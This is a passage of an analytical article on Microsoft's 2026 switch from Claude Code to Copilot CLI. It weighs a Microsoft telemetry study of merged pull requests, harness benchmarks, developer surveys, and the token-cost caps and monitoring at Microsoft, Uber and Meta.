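A designer with one prototype has far less to move than the login team. The prototype is ordinary code, which Copilot CLI can open. But someone who learned to code by asking an agent may be stuck when a connection fails and the fix is in a configuration file. The June 23 release helped by letting users set up outside tools through a form. Voice input had arrived three weeks earlier. Those who disliked the command line could use GitHub's new desktop app for Copilot, which was generally available by July 1, though Claude Code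 already had a desktop app.

Claude Code could undo its own edits in a folder without Git, the standard system for recording changes to code, but Copilot CLI could not until August. This gap mattered more to designers than to engineers, because professional engineers use Git for nearly everything, while a beginner's prototype may be in a plain folder.

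## What Microsoft's usage data showed about the two tools

In a July 2026 paper, Murphy-Hill and colleagues matched Microsoft's telemetry (automatic records of who used a tool and when) to the pull requests merged by tens of thousands of its engineers, with data up to April 29. This is the best public measurement of Claude Code and Copilot CLI in Microsoft's everyday work. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, the tool Microsoft kept, than in weeks when they didn't. For Claude Code, the increase was 11.4%.

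The paper is good evidence that coding agents helped Microsoft's engineers merge more code, but much weaker evidence that Copilot CLI was the better tool. Different people used the two tools, and the comparison does not account for how often they used them or what they used them for.

### Who tried Copilot CLI

The researchers first studied who took up Copilot CLI, looking at whether each engineer tried it for the first time in a given week. They left out people with Claude Code licenses, so the engineers in this part weren't choosing between the two tools.

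The best predictor of whether an engineer would try Copilot CLI was whether the people around them already used it. The odds were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the engineer's skip-level peers (colleagues whose managers report to the same higher manager) used it, and 82% higher when the engineer's own manager did.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an engineer has a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week, the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Increasing those odds by 216% multiplies them by 3.16, to about 0.064, which corresponds to a 6% chance. If the engineer's manager used the tool, the chance would instead be 3.6%. At low chances like these, odds and probabilities grow by about the same factor. But if the starting chance were 30%, the same 216% increase in odds would raise it only to about 58%, less than double.

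The data can't establish that engineers picked up the tool from each other. For example, one director might have 20 engineers building a new web service with good automated tests, while another has 20 maintaining old driver code that coding agents handle badly. Many engineers in the first group would adopt Copilot CLI even if none of them ever mentioned it to a colleague. The telemetry would look the same as if they had picked it up from each other.

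Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that this is a general problem. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected, and contagion is the influence they have on each other. To separate the two, a researcher has to make strong assumptions about how influence works, or assume that the recorded traits capture everything relevant about each person. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate homophily from contagion, and add that a manager who uses a tool may also tell the team to use it, which is different from the team learning by example.

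They still advise companies to make employees' use of these tools visible to their colleagues. This makes sense if engineers copy each other, but it would not help the driver team in the example much.

Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. They also had 31% higher odds of staying with it, which the researchers defined as using it on at least 5 of the 14 days from first use. People who already used Copilot in a code editor were more likely to try the command-line version but less likely to stay, perhaps because they could return to a familiar tool. Seniority had a modest effect on first use. Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of trying the tool than mid-level engineers, while those in one senior grade had about 22% higher odds.

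### The January rise in merged pull requests

The second part of the paper examines both tools' effect on output. The researchers estimated how much the engineers who adopted a tool would have merged without it. They did this with a synthetic control, a stand-in for the adopters built from people who never adopted.

The adopters were engineers with a recent record of merged pull requests who used either tool between January 5 and 11. To build the stand-in, the researchers randomly split engineers who had never used either tool into ten groups and calculated each group's average merged pull requests per day. They then used 461 days of data from before January 5 to fit a statistical model that combined the ten averages to track the adopters' output. They used the same combination to predict the adopters' output for the next 115 days. If a holiday slowed work across the company, the ten groups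 merged fewer pull requests, which lowered the prediction too.

The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

The researchers ran a placebo test, repeating the procedure as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025, when there was no comparable rollout. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%, so the method did not produce a large increase in its absence. But the test can't rule out that something else affected the adopters in January. An engineer who installs a coding agent in the first week of the year may well be about to start a large coding project, and would have merged more code anyway.

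The gain also seems to have lasted, at 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The drop may be real, but the two intervals overlap a good deal, so it could also be chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with research on Cursor by Hao He and colleagues, who found that an early gain in open-source projects had disappeared by the third month.

The paper is slightly unclear about whom the 24.0% describes. Its text includes people who used both tools, but the chart caption describes the group as single-tool adopters. Either way, the figure combines data from the two products. It supports giving engineers a coding agent, which Microsoft continued to do after June, but it is not evidence for choosing one product over the other.

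### Comparing an engineer's own weeks

The researchers' other method compares each engineer's weeks with a tool to the same engineer's weeks without it. They used a Poisson model, a standard choice for counts such as pull requests, in which the influences multiply:

expected merged pull requests = engineer's usual rate × week's company-wide factor × tool factor

The engineer's usual rate accounts for skill, role and anything else about the person that stays the same. The week's factor accounts for holidays and other events that affect everyone. The tool factor captures any remaining change in weeks when the engineer used the tools. For both tools together, it corresponds to 15.0% more merged pull requests in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more.

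A busy week can look like a tool effect. An engineer with five clear days for coding will probably open the agent on all five, and would merge more pull requests than usual even if the agent were useless. The model has no term for hours worked. Vacations could cause a similar problem if they stay in the data, because a week off counts as a week without the tool and without pull requests. If an engineer merges four pull requests every working week, and one in ten of the weeks without the tool is a vacation, the weeks without the tool average 3.6 pull requests. Weeks with the tool then look 11% better even though the tool had no effect.

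Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) examined this more carefully for an earlier form of Copilot in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*. They followed 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organization over 43 weeks of 2025, controlling for time spent in code editors and web browsers and excluding weeks with less than ten hours of computer activity. The same engineer completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks with similar coding time but no Copilot use. The increase was 21.0% in weeks of light use and 39.4% in weeks of moderate use.

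They then tested other explanations. If engineers were just more energetic in those weeks, their use of Microsoft's AI in Word or Outlook should also have predicted more pull requests, but it made almost no difference. If a deadline had lifted the whole team's output, an engineer's Copilot use should have predicted more output from teammates, but the difference was only 1% or 2%. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy use, so they weren't writing more code by reviewing less.

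An engineer can inflate a count of pull requests by splitting one change into several, so the most useful check is their size. Heilman and colleagues found that pull requests touching seven or more files increased the most, by 70% in the heaviest weeks. When they excluded pull requests that changed only configuration or documentation files, the increase was 58%, larger than the overall figure.

These results make the July findings more believable. Hours worked and splitting work into smaller pull requests probably don't explain the whole gain from using an AI coding tool. Some doubt remains because neither study can detect whether an engineer happened to get easier work or felt more motivated in a given week. The July study also measures use in days per week, which Heilman and colleagues describe as largely a proxy for days spent coding.

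The earlier study also isn't an independent check, since all three authors work at Microsoft and Murphy-Hill worked on both papers. It covers Copilot in code editors, not Copilot CLI or Claude Code. So it supports the general method of comparing weeks with and without a tool, but it can't settle a comparison between two tools.

### The gap between Copilot CLI and Claude Code

For that comparison, Murphy-Hill and colleagues included only engineers who had used exactly one of the two tools. They also recorded whether an engineer used the tool at all that week instead of counting the days of use.

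| Tool used that week | Increase in merged pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.4% | 9.4% to 13.6% |
| Copilot CLI | 24.9% | 23.0% to 26.8% |

By the model's estimates, an engineer who merges four pull requests in a typical week without an agent would merge about 5.0 with Copilot CLI (4 × 1.249) or about 4.5 with Claude Code (4 × 1.114). The difference is roughly one pull request every two weeks, or almost nine over the 16 weeks of the study if each tool were used every week.

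The intervals are narrow and far apart, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. But the example involves two different engineers, and we can't tell from a narrow interval whether the second would have gained as much as the first by using Copilot CLI.

Unequal access to the tools is one reason to doubt the comparison, which covered only engineers who used a single tool. It excluded engineers with Claude Code who also tried Copilot CLI, but most Copilot CLI users couldn't get Claude Code, so they stayed in. This removed many keen experimenters from the Claude Code group but kept similar engineers in the Copilot CLI group. If keen experimenters also get more out of coding agents, which seems likely, this exclusion alone would make Copilot CLI look better.

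It also removed many of the people the May decision affected most, the engineers who had used both tools as Microsoft had asked.

Comparing engineers with themselves controls for how much they normally merge, but not for how much an agent helps them. Someone working on a new web service may gain a lot, while someone working on old driver code may gain little with either tool. The paper has evidence that gains vary from person to person. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more, and the increase was larger for more junior engineers and for more senior managers.

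Another problem is that the yes-or-no measure counts one day of use the same as five. Claude Code's 11.4% is below the 15.0% the researchers found for three-day weeks with the tools pooled. Copilot CLI's 24.9% is about what would result if 72% of weeks had three days of use and 28% had five or more. The whole gap could therefore appear between two identical tools if one group used theirs on more days. Apart from the single-tool rule, there is no particular reason to think Claude Code users used their tool on fewer days, but the comparison doesn't rule it out.

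Engineers may also have used the two tools for different work. One engineer might spend a week using Claude Code on a bug that has baffled the team for a month, and merge a single fix. Another might spend the week writing routine tests with Copilot CLI and merge four small pull requests, which would count as four times the output. Heilman and colleagues checked the size of pull requests for Copilot in code editors, but the comparison of the two command-line tools has no such check.

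The comparison also doesn't control for the model. Copilot CLI offered models from several companies, so some of the difference attributed to the harness may be due to the model an engineer picked.

Even if the gap in merged pull requests is real, the gap in software releases could be smaller. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's internal data. Agents that work alongside the developer, including Claude Code, raised the number of pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code. If the same proportion applied at Microsoft, which is far from certain, 24.9% more pull requests would mean about 8% more releases, and 11.4% would mean between 3% and 4%.

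The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They disclose this in the paper and say they were under no explicit pressure. They also used GitHub Copilot, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, to write a first draft and the code behind every result. Microsoft was telling its engineers to adopt the same combination. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the researchers published their intervals, listed most of the weaknesses themselves and did not call Copilot CLI the better tool. Still, researchers whose employer sells one of the two products might look less hard for reasons to doubt a result in its favor.

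### The researchers' two explanations

The gap surprised Murphy-Hill and colleagues, because public comparisons in early 2026 generally rated Claude Code higher for work that an agent does on its own. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different kinds of tasks, or that Copilot CLI may have worked better for Microsoft's employees because Microsoft owns GitHub and could fit the harness to the way its engineers work.

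The second explanation matches the reason Jha gave in the memo, and some evidence supports it. GitHub tests its harness on tasks from large codebases inside GitHub and Microsoft, so its developers would notice if a change made the tool worse on Microsoft's code. On Win-Hill, an internal test set that runs in Windows containers, Copilot CLI did at least as well as the model makers' own tools with all four models tested, though the margins may be due to chance. GitHub also reported the best of five runs instead of the average for its smaller test sets, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

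*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026), a more direct test, points the other way. It tested Claude Code and GitHub Copilot on the same 101 bugs from Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and operations software for smaller companies. The code is in AL, a language made for that product, and most of the bugs came from an application with more than two million lines. If Copilot CLI had an advantage on Microsoft's own code, this would be a natural place to find it.

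In each comparison, both tools used the same Claude model and attempted every bug five times. With Claude Opus 4.5, Copilot fixed 58.4% and Claude Code 57.4%. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code was ahead, at 68.5% to 65.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came closer. Switching Copilot from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 made a larger difference, raising its score from 59.8% to 65.1%. The tests used versions of the tools from January and February 2026, the period the telemetry covers. Both authors work at Microsoft, but they found no significant advantage for Copilot.

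Outside Microsoft, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code and two other harnesses, but not in Copilot CLI. They also repeated runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on about 13% of 45 hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Some pairings showed larger differences. With one DeepSeek model, for example, a harness called OpenCode beat a simpler one by 14 points. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, all three harnesses were within two points of each other on the larger task set.

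If Claude does about as well in one harness as in another, it would be surprising for a harness to more than double the gain in merged pull requests. But these tests ran without an engineer, and a tool that asks fewer needless questions or connects more easily to Microsoft's internal systems could save a person time without fixing more bugs in an unattended test. The second explanation is therefore still possible, but the first is more likely, as are differences in who used each tool and how often.

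### What engineers preferred

Warren's sources said that Microsoft's engineers preferred Claude Code. Surveys of developers elsewhere agree, although none of them asked about Copilot CLI by itself.

*AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Gergely, 2026) reports a survey that asked subscribers to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, which AI tools they loved using most. Of the 906 respondents, 46% mentioned Claude Code, 19% Cursor and 9% GitHub Copilot. Newsletter subscribers probably follow new tools more closely than most engineers do. People also rarely name a tool they haven't used as a favorite, and Claude Code was less common at large companies, where Copilot was more widely used and better liked. Microsoft is a very large company, but its engineers had access to Claude Code, which many people at other large companies lacked.

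A broader survey, JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), covered more than 10,000 developers in January. Claude Code had the highest satisfaction of any tool, at 91%, and the highest score for willingness to recommend, at 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Copilot was still more widely used then, but Claude Code had overtaken it by the follow-up, JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covered more than 15,000 developers.

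| Share of developers using the tool at work | January 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |

JetBrains sells coding tools that compete with both products, so it has little reason to favor either. But "GitHub Copilot" in these surveys covers all Copilot products, including the older code completion, and Copilot CLI was still a preview in January. A developer who was bored with Copilot's editor suggestions may never have opened the command-line tool. The surveys make it plausible that Microsoft's engineers preferred Claude Code, but they don't show how those engineers would have rated the two agents side by side.

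The researchers' own survey, which followed the internal training day, received 609 responses and gave a milder picture. Respondents, who were probably keener than average, called both tools "impressively good and only getting better". Murphy-Hill and colleagues use the answers mainly to illustrate the telemetry and concede that the answers don't explain why Copilot CLI came out ahead.

The survey is more useful on how an agent might raise output. One senior developer said that on some coding tasks each exchange with the agent took 10 to 15 minutes, which the developer spent reviewing other people's work or sitting in meetings. Another took on larger changes than before, such as splitting a huge test project into five files. Some respondents worried that junior colleagues would not learn to recognize poor code. The telemetry showed larger gains in merged pull requests for juniors than for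 mid-level engineers, but a count of pull requests doesn't measure that skill.

Engineers could prefer Claude Code and still merge more pull requests with Copilot CLI. People may like a tool because it helps with their hardest problems, and weeks spent on hard problems tend to produce few pull requests. The preference reports and the telemetry don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

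### What managers could have known in May

Jha probably didn't have the 24.9% and 11.4% figures when he wrote his memo, though they would have been useful to him. The researchers counted a pull request as merged if it was completed within 28 days of being created. For one created on April 29, that period ended on May 27, almost two weeks after Warren reported the decision. The paper's reference list also shows that the researchers were still consulting sources on May 20.

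Microsoft had the telemetry all along, so managers could have seen an early version of the analysis, or an executive could have asked in April for a simple count of which tool's users were merging more. That count might have agreed with the published result or contradicted it. No public document shows that anyone looked, so the July paper isn't evidence that Microsoft chose Copilot CLI because it raised output more.

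### What a switch would do

The figures also don't show what happened to engineers who changed tools. The Claude Code user from the earlier example merges about 4.5 pull requests a week with the tool. If Copilot CLI caused the larger gain, that number might rise to about 5.0 after the switch. If the gap came from the kind of work or the number of days, it would stay at about 4.5. Output might even fall for a few weeks while the engineer rebuilt connections and permissions.

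Measuring the effect of the switch would require data on the same people before and after the deadline, and a comparison group. Suppose former Claude Code users went from 4.5 to 4.7 merged pull requests a week, while engineers who had used Copilot CLI all along went from 5.0 to 5.1. The second group's rise of 0.1 would reflect whatever else changed that summer. Subtracting it from the first group's rise of 0.2 would give an estimated effect of 0.1 pull requests a week. The forced deadline would help, because engineers didn't choose when to move.

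Hua (2026) studied a similar forced switch between models in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. A US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable from June 12 to July 1, and most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Hua followed 297 of them on public GitHub projects and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

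That share had little room to rise because more than 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged, nearly always by the people who wrote them. Hua also counted merged pull requests per week around six ordinary model upgrades. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. Changing the harness is different from changing the model, but the effects may well be much smaller among developers who stay on the same projects than a comparison of two separate groups would suggest.

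A similar study at Microsoft would have to account for the suspension of Fable 5, which covered almost all of the last three weeks before the June 30 deadline. It could compare the weeks before June 12 with the weeks from late July on, when engineers had also had some time to get used to the new tool. Microsoft has the records for this, but its published data stops in April.

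## Spending figures and the cost motive

Canceling a Claude Code license saves Microsoft less than it might seem, because most of the cost of a coding agent is usually in the tokens. For one engineer, the monthly cost is:

license fee + (tokens used × price per token)

Canceling the license removes the fee, while the token charges depend on how the engineer then uses Copilot CLI.

### One engineer's monthly bill

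Suppose an engineer's agent reads 200 million tokens in a month and writes 4 million. Because the harness keeps resending the prompt, perhaps 180 million of the input tokens are cached. At GitHub's listed prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 20 million fresh input tokens cost $60 and the output costs $60. The cached tokens, at a tenth of the fresh input price, cost $54, for a monthly total of $174.

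Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at a third of those prices ($1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens), so the same tokens would cost $58. The table adds a hypothetical $20 monthly fee for the Claude Code license.

| Tool and model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet, including the fee | $194 |
| Copilot CLI with Sonnet, same tokens | $174 |
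| Copilot CLI with Sonnet, 10% fewer tokens | $157 |
| Copilot CLI, half the work on Haiku | $116 |
| Copilot CLI, all the work on Haiku | $58 |

Dropping the license saves about 10%, and the total saving rises to 40% if half the work also moves from Sonnet to the cheaper Haiku. Haiku is a weaker model and may need more attempts, but it would have to use three times as many tokens to cost as much as Sonnet.

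The example leaves out a fee for Copilot because Microsoft's engineers already had it. An outside company pays $39 a month for a Copilot Enterprise license, but the blog post *Your AI Coding Budget Is About to Break* points out that this includes $39 of credits, so the customer is mostly paying for tokens in advance.

Because Microsoft owns GitHub, its actual cost for Claude in Copilot CLI is what it pays Anthropic. The Information reported in May that Microsoft can use OpenAI's models for free until 2032. If that is right, moving work from Claude to GPT would save Microsoft more than the price lists suggest, since it would pay only for the computing.

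If Microsoft expected the June switch to save a lot of money, it was probably counting on engineers to use Claude less after moving to Copilot CLI.

### Two estimates of spending on Anthropic

In January 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft had recently been on pace to spend nearly $500 million a year on Anthropic's AI "to power Microsoft products", citing one person with direct knowledge. Those products included GitHub Copilot and the Office applications, according to The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers*. Much of that money therefore paid for customers' use of Microsoft products.

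The second estimate became public only in October. According to The Information, Microsoft executives had projected "earlier this year" that the company was on track to spend at least $1 billion a year on its own employees' use of Anthropic's technology.

The two figures measure different things, and they may overlap, since Microsoft's employees also use Copilot. Together, they don't show that Microsoft's bill had doubled.

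The $1 billion comes to $10,000 a year for each of Microsoft's roughly 100,000 software engineers, or about $830 a month. The average per user was probably lower, because designers, project managers and other staff also used these tools. Even $10,000 a year, though a lot for developer software, is small next to an engineer's salary, so whether it was worth paying depended on how much more the engineers got done.

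### August: "tokenmaxxing" and the $28,000 month

Microsoft had spent years encouraging employees to use AI. Some people across the industry responded by "tokenmaxxing", or using tokens just to rank high on an internal dashboard. *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, August 5, 2026) reported that Microsoft had introduced new limits on token use. The title quotes an internal memo from Jay Parikh, who also told staff to focus on results that matter to customers.

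The first figures for individual employees came three weeks later, from a spreadsheet in which Microsoft workers voluntarily share their pay. In 2026 the spreadsheet gained a column for monthly AI use in dollars. One person in Customer and Partner Solutions reported $28,000 in 28 days. The median was about $300. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* credits the figures to Gadget Review, but the French article *Un employé dépense 28 000 $ en tokens IA en 28 jours* traces the analysis to Business Insider.

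| Division | Median for 28 days | Highest amount reported |
|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | $16,000 |
| Security | $526 | $10,000 |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | Not given |
| Cloud and AI | $325 | $15,000 |
| Experiences + Devices | $250 | Not given |
| Azure | $241 | Not given |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | $28,000 |

The $28,000 figure was about 200 times the median in that person's division, and TechRadar says it may be an error. Only about 350 of more than 223,000 employees filled in the column, all voluntarily. People with unusually high figures may be more likely to share them than people who rarely used Copilot.

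Even so, the pattern is believable, because a few people who run several agents all day can easily use 50 times as much as a typical colleague.

The $250 median for Experiences + Devices doesn't measure what Claude Code had cost that division, because its engineers were supposed to have stopped using the tool by then and the column covers AI use in general. A comparable figure for April would be far more useful, but none is public.

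Edison, in *One Microsoft Employee Spent $28,000 on AI in 28 Days*, says that employee's spending prompted token budgets and a companywide switch to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It is doubtful that the spending prompted the budgets, because Moore had reported the new limits three weeks before the spreadsheet story, and a projected bill of $1 billion was reason enough for Microsoft to look at costs. The model switch, if Edison is right about it, matters more because it saves the most in the worked example.

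### October: a smaller budget and closer monitoring

The Information's October report had much more on how Microsoft was reducing this spending. The fullest public summary is a Chinese-language news flash from the financial site Sina Finance (新浪财经), *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026). It attributes the $1 billion projection to two people who knew about the spending. One of them said that Microsoft had since cut the planned amount by more than a third, after telling employees to use Claude less and Microsoft's own AI tools more.

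Executives including Parikh and Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told staff to be careful about which models they used for coding. They told managers to monitor their teams' AI use and to favor models from companies other than Anthropic. A current employee said that executives can now see each person's daily AI use and which models they use in GitHub Copilot.

Microsoft also recently lowered individual spending limits in its Cloud and AI group, which has more than 60,000 employees. Each person had been able to use $100,000 worth of AI models a month, and the limit is now about $10,000 in most cases. Current employees said that some engineers were unhappy and felt less free to use the models.

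Microsoft replied that engineers remained free to pick other models, Kanchwala reported. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer may still select Claude, knowing that a manager can see the choice and has orders to discourage it. But that freedom had at least one exception, since in June Microsoft had barred staff from using Claude Fable 5.

Microsoft reduced a forecast, so its actual spending may still have risen. If the forecast was exactly $1 billion, a cut of more than a third leaves less than $670 million, which could still be more than Microsoft spent on internal use the year before. Forecasts of this kind are also unreliable. Kanchwala cites a Wall Street Journal report on a survey of nearly 400 businesses, of which only 11% could accurately predict their AI spending. Some of the reduction may be Microsoft correcting a forecast that was too high.

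The cut applied to Microsoft's own staff. Microsoft was still selling Claude to its cloud customers, as the technology site IT Home (IT之家) noted in *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026).

### Whom a $10,000 cap restrains

Almost nobody's spending was near the old monthly limit or the new one, which is 90% lower. Median spending in Cloud and AI was $325 a month, about 3% of the new limit. The engineer in the worked example, who spends $174 a month on Sonnet, could do 57 times as much work before reaching it.

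If all 60,000 people in the group spent the $10,000 limit every month, the bill would be $7.2 billion a year, seven times the projection for all of Microsoft. At the old limit, it would have been $72 billion. Neither limit can have been an ordinary budget, and both look more like safeguards against runaway agents and extreme users.

Suppose that out of 1,000 engineers, 980 spend $500 a month, 15 spend $5,000 and 5 spend $15,000. Together they spend $640,000. A $10,000 cap affects only the five highest spenders and saves $25,000, or about 4%.

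The $10,000 cap could have produced the whole one-third cut only if everyone in Cloud and AI had been spending $15,000. That was the most anyone in the group reported on the spreadsheet, and reducing it to $10,000 saves a third. For anyone who spent less, the cap saves a smaller share or nothing.

The spreadsheet is small and could easily have missed heavier users. The new cap would save Microsoft $1.08 million a year on each person who had been using the full $100,000 every month, so about 310 such people would account for a third of $1 billion. They would make up only half a percent of the group, but each would have to spend more than three times as much as the most extreme reported case, all year round. Microsoft also lowered the cap only recently, so the change had little time to affect the year's total.

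The limits may still affect engineers who spend well below $10,000. Someone who knows a manager sees daily totals might close an idle session or try a cheaper model first. But most of the reduction probably came from steering people to other models or from a better forecast.

A per-person cap can also miss work that no person starts. Uber reports that automated agents, which review code or repair failed tests, start a growing share of its agent sessions. At Microsoft, a nightly script like the login team's could use tokens all year without anyone typing anything. It isn't public whether Microsoft counts that use against anyone's limit.

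### Uber's figures under Microsoft's name

Many websites give much more precise figures for Microsoft than any of these. Enterprise DNA, for example, describes a rollout to about 5,000 Microsoft engineers, of whom 84% to 95% were using Claude Code by April at a cost of $500 to $2,000 each per month. It says the division spent its whole annual AI budget within months. SentiSense's *Microsoft Pulls Back from Claude Code Amid High AI Coding Costs* repeats the percentages, the cost per engineer and the claim about the budget.

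These appear to be Uber's figures. Another Enterprise DNA article gives the same number of engineers (5,000), percentages and monthly cost for Uber.

The account of an exhausted budget comes from an April interview with Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, in The Information. Naga said that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". No one at Microsoft has publicly made a comparable statement.

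Orosz (2026), in *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, published adoption figures supplied by Uber. In March, 84% of Uber's developers counted as users of coding agents of any kind, including agents inside a code editor. Use of Claude Code alone rose from 32% in December to 63% in February. Later articles often conflated the two measures. The Next Web, for instance, reported that Claude Code use at Uber jumped from 32% to 84%.

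The 95% figure, which Naga gave in a LinkedIn post, is broader still. It is the share of Uber's engineers who use any AI tool at least once a month, even if only to ask a chatbot one question.

The cost of $500 to $2,000 per engineer is the hardest to trace. It appeared as early as April 17 in Market Briefs' *Uber Torches Entire 2026 AI Budget on Claude Code in Four Months* (2026), which gives it as Uber's cost but cites no document or named person. Other accounts disagree about what it means. *Your AI Coding Budget Is About to Break* describes it as a range for active engineers. According to DesignRush's *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*, the average at Uber was only $150 to $250 a month, and heavy users reached $2,000. None of these sources is strong, so the figure is weakly supported even for Uber.

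The Miami Herald correctly attributed the usage and cost figures to Uber but misreported another figure, saying that Uber had used up a $3.4 billion AI budget in four months. The $3.4 billion was Uber's research and development spending for all of 2025. Even at $2,000 a month each, 5,000 engineers would spend $40 million in four months, a little over 1% of $3.4 billion.

Uber's spending figures were easy to mistake for Microsoft's. Both companies gave Claude Code to thousands of people in December 2025, and writers looking for a cost figure to accompany the May news had one for Uber but none for Microsoft. On May 18, *Microsoft Cancels Internal Anthropic Licenses* (Low, 2026) mentioned both Microsoft's cancellation and the exhausted annual budgets in its headline, though its text correctly named Uber as the company that had exhausted its budget. A week later, SentiSense attributed the figures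 to Microsoft.

The error was still circulating in October, mixed with accurate information. *Claude太贵了！微软砍掉超三成预算，Meta用户直接腰斩* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, attributes the $500 to $2,000 figure to Microsoft, though it came from another company's bill. The article then describes Guthrie's and Parikh's instructions and the lower cap before the May cancellation, as if they had led to it. According to Sina Finance's summary, however, Microsoft lowered the cap only recently, months after the cancellation. The misattributed figure and the order of events would make the case for the cost motive seem almost complete to a reader.

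### How Uber and Meta reduced their use

Uber's real response makes a useful comparison because Uber doesn't sell a coding agent. It had a cost problem and no product to protect.

Uber kept Claude Code but limited what employees could spend. By early June, each employee could spend up to $1,500 a month on each coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), so someone who used both Claude Code and Cursor could spend $3,000. Microsoft's later cap was more than six times Uber's limit for a single tool.

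Uber then made each session cheaper. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that by late August the company's costs were falling while use was rising. Uber showed engineers the running cost of a session on screen and experimented with open-weight models, which a company can run without paying the developer for each token.

Two of Uber's changes affected how much text the harness resends and what that text costs. Uber limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even for models that can handle a million. It also kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes. At the Sonnet prices above, resending a 400,000-token session after a ten-minute break costs $1.20 if the cache lasts five minutes and 12 cents if it lasts an hour, excluding any charge for storing the text.

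Microsoft could have tried all of these measures with Claude Code in the spring. If cost had been the only problem, it would have had every reason to, since engineers would have kept the tool they liked. Instead it removed the tool and kept the models, which is hard to explain as a way to save money on tokens. The comparison with Uber is some of the better evidence that Microsoft also had another motive. It isn't conclusive, because Microsoft had its own substitute ready and Uber didn't, so Microsoft could drop Claude Code much more easily.

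Meta is closer to Microsoft in size and in having its own tools. According to IT之家, it had laid off about 10% of its staff in the spring. If those cuts affected its 60,000 or so Claude Code users in proportion, they would explain only 6,000 of the 30,000 users it lost. Meta had also pushed staff toward two in-house tools. MetaCode had more than 30,000 internal users by October, and Muse Code, which launched in August, had more than 6,000.

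Meta still spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in the latest 28 days, or about $3,500 for each remaining user. At that rate, it would spend nearly $1.4 billion in a year, more than Microsoft originally projected for all internal use of Anthropic's technology.

The number of people who stop using a tool is therefore a poor guide to savings. If the 30,000 people who stopped had each been spending $300 a month, Meta would have saved $9 million a month, less than a tenth of what it was still paying. We don't know how much they spent, but people who barely use a tool are the easiest to move off it. Canceling thousands of licenses could likewise have saved Microsoft little if its few hundred heaviest users carried on with Claude in Copilot CLI.

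Muse Code also runs on Meta's own model, so when an engineer moves to it, Meta stops paying Anthropic for that work. Microsoft's switch to Copilot CLI did not automatically produce the same saving.

### From the October cuts back to May

By October, Microsoft was clearly trying to spend less on Claude, but it is harder to tell how much cost influenced the decision it had made five months earlier.

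The $1 billion projection is the strongest link between Microsoft's spending and its decision to end the Claude Code program. If the executives had the projection by early May, they knew when they made the decision that their employees' use of Anthropic's technology would be very expensive, and it would be strange if that played no part. But the October article dates the projection only to "earlier this year", which could mean February or July. The unnamed sources who mentioned operating expenses to Warren in May make the earlier date more plausible, though they gave no figure.

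The later instructions also fit a plan to move everyone to Copilot CLI first and then push them toward cheaper models. But the same events would have followed if Microsoft had moved its engineers to benefit Copilot and started worrying about costs in July. An internal document from the spring setting a target for Claude use inside Copilot CLI would show which explanation is right, but none has surfaced.

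Other companies were limiting AI use over the same months. The Information reported that Meta was limiting employees' AI spending and that AT&T had begun restricting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot. It also cited reports that Walmart and Uber had capped the use of coding tools and that Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard of its heaviest AI users. Microsoft's executives could have come to share this concern about spending over the summer without having had it in May. AT&T's decision also suggests that Copilot itself can be expensive, so a company that moves its engineers to it can still end up restricting their use.

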